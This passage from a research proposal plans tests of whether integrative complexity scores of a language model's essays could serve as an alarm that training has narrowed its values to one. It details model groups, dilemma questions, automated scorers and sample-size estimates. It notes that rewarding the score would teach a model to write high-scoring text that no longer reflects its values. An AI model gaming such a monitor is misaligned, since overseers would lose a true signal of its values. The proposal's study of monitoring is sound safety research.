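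*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on choices calculated from a formula in which one number sets the weight of a moral concern. The same technique could produce a series of models that give one value, say, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the weight. If complexity scores fell only at 100 per cent, the drop would come too late to be a warning.

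A full test would need at least four groups of models:

| What the training rewards | If the proposal is right, the score should | A different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that serve one value, with the text ungraded | Fall | Narrowing doesn't show in the text |
| The same choices, plus text that raters find balanced | Fall | A balanced style hides narrowing |
| Short, blunt text, with choices left alone | Stay level | Style alone sets off an alarm |
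| An unrelated skill, such as arithmetic | Stay level | Any training can set off an alarm |

The first group should cover several different values, because the score might detect a narrow value but miss a broad one. A utilitarian model would still have to discuss health, wages and friendship, while a model that cared only about obeying its user would have much less to discuss.

### Questions, baselines and scorers

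Each question should set two values against each other and keep the same wording throughout the test. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) offers a possible starting point of 450 political dilemmas, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. GPT-4.1 wrote them and American annotators checked them. Political sides are not the same as values, so someone would have to label the values each dilemma involves. The logic check from the Google DeepMind study would also help, since a model can avoid a trade-off if some option satisfies both values. New questions would be safer than published ones, which a model may have seen in training.

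Researchers should add questions that require weighing trade-offs but don't involve moral values, such as whether a small firm should pay more for faster computer storage. A model that had become terse would score lower on both kinds of question, while a model whose values had narrowed should score lower mainly on the moral ones.

Because models differ in style, each model's scores after training should be compared with its own scores from before training rather than with people's scores. The instructions and length limit should be the same both times, since longer texts tend to score higher.

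The choices should come from separate conversations, so that writing an essay doesn't influence them. They would show how many values count and whether minor values still settle ties. Researchers have compared people's complexity scores with their choices. *Integrative and syntactic complexity's role in decision-making under uncertainty* gives the example of a participant in a task with coloured balls, who would score 1 for choosing the blue ball because it seemed safest. The same design would work for models. Unlike a person, a model can answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering its earlier answers, so researchers could estimate both its typical score and its typical choice.

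Scorers should report dialectical and elaborative complexity separately, since a model with one value might concede less but develop its own view at greater length.

Scoring thousands of answers by hand would be slow. In *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions*, Madl and Cook-Greuter (2026) built a language-model scorer and calibrated its measure of complexity on texts like those they then tested. The measure agreed with human integrative complexity scores at .73 and .77, where 1 is perfect agreement, on two sets of texts: 155 paragraphs from UBC's training materials and 2,344 online comments. Giving a model the scoring manual may not be enough. In the main part of their work, on a different test of psychological maturity, two leading models with the full manual matched the expert in only 40 to 45 per cent of cases. People wrote all of these texts, so researchers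 would have to check the scorer again on text by AI models.

Developers should also keep the score out of the reward. If training favoured high-scoring answers, the model would learn to write them, and the score would no longer indicate anything about its values.

### How many answers and how many models

The number of questions needed depends on the size of the fall. The average would fall by 0.5 if 25 per cent of answers dropped from 3 to 1, and by 0.3 if 15 per cent did.

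The estimates below assume that a model answers each question once before training and once after, that true scores have a standard deviation of 1, and that the two true scores for the same question correlate at .5. The test should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For the two automatic scorers, the estimates assume that .75 and .21 of the variation in scores is real. The second figure is the square of AutoIC's correlation of .46 with human scores of paragraphs.

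| Average fall | Perfect scorer | Language-model scorer (.75) | AutoIC (.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 30 questions | about 50 | about 270 |
| 0.3 | about 90 questions | about 150 | about 740 |

These numbers are small enough for a university laboratory, but they only allow researchers to detect a fall in one model's score. To find out whether narrowing values caused the fall, researchers have to compare many training runs, because scores will also drift for other reasons, as they apparently would have in the Google DeepMind study.

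Researchers would need about 17 models with narrowed values and 17 without if narrowing lowers the average score by 0.3 more than other training does, and if the change in score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, including the error left after averaging 150 questions. Asking each model 150 questions before and after training would produce 10,200 answers, or twice as many with the non-moral questions. If narrowing lowered the score by only 0.15 more than other training, they would need about 64 models in each group. These figures are guesses, since nobody has measured how much complexity scores vary between training runs. A pilot with five or six models in each group would give a first estimate of that variation.

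Even if the groups' scores differed significantly, the score would not be a good alarm. With a difference of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, an alarm set halfway between the two averages would miss about 31 per cent of the narrowed models and wrongly flag about 31 per cent of the others. Since most training runs presumably don't narrow a model's values to one, most alarms would be false, as they would be for terrorist attacks. For both error rates to be 5 per cent, the averages would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations apart. With a fall of 0.3, the standard deviation of the change in score between runs would therefore have to be less than 0.1.
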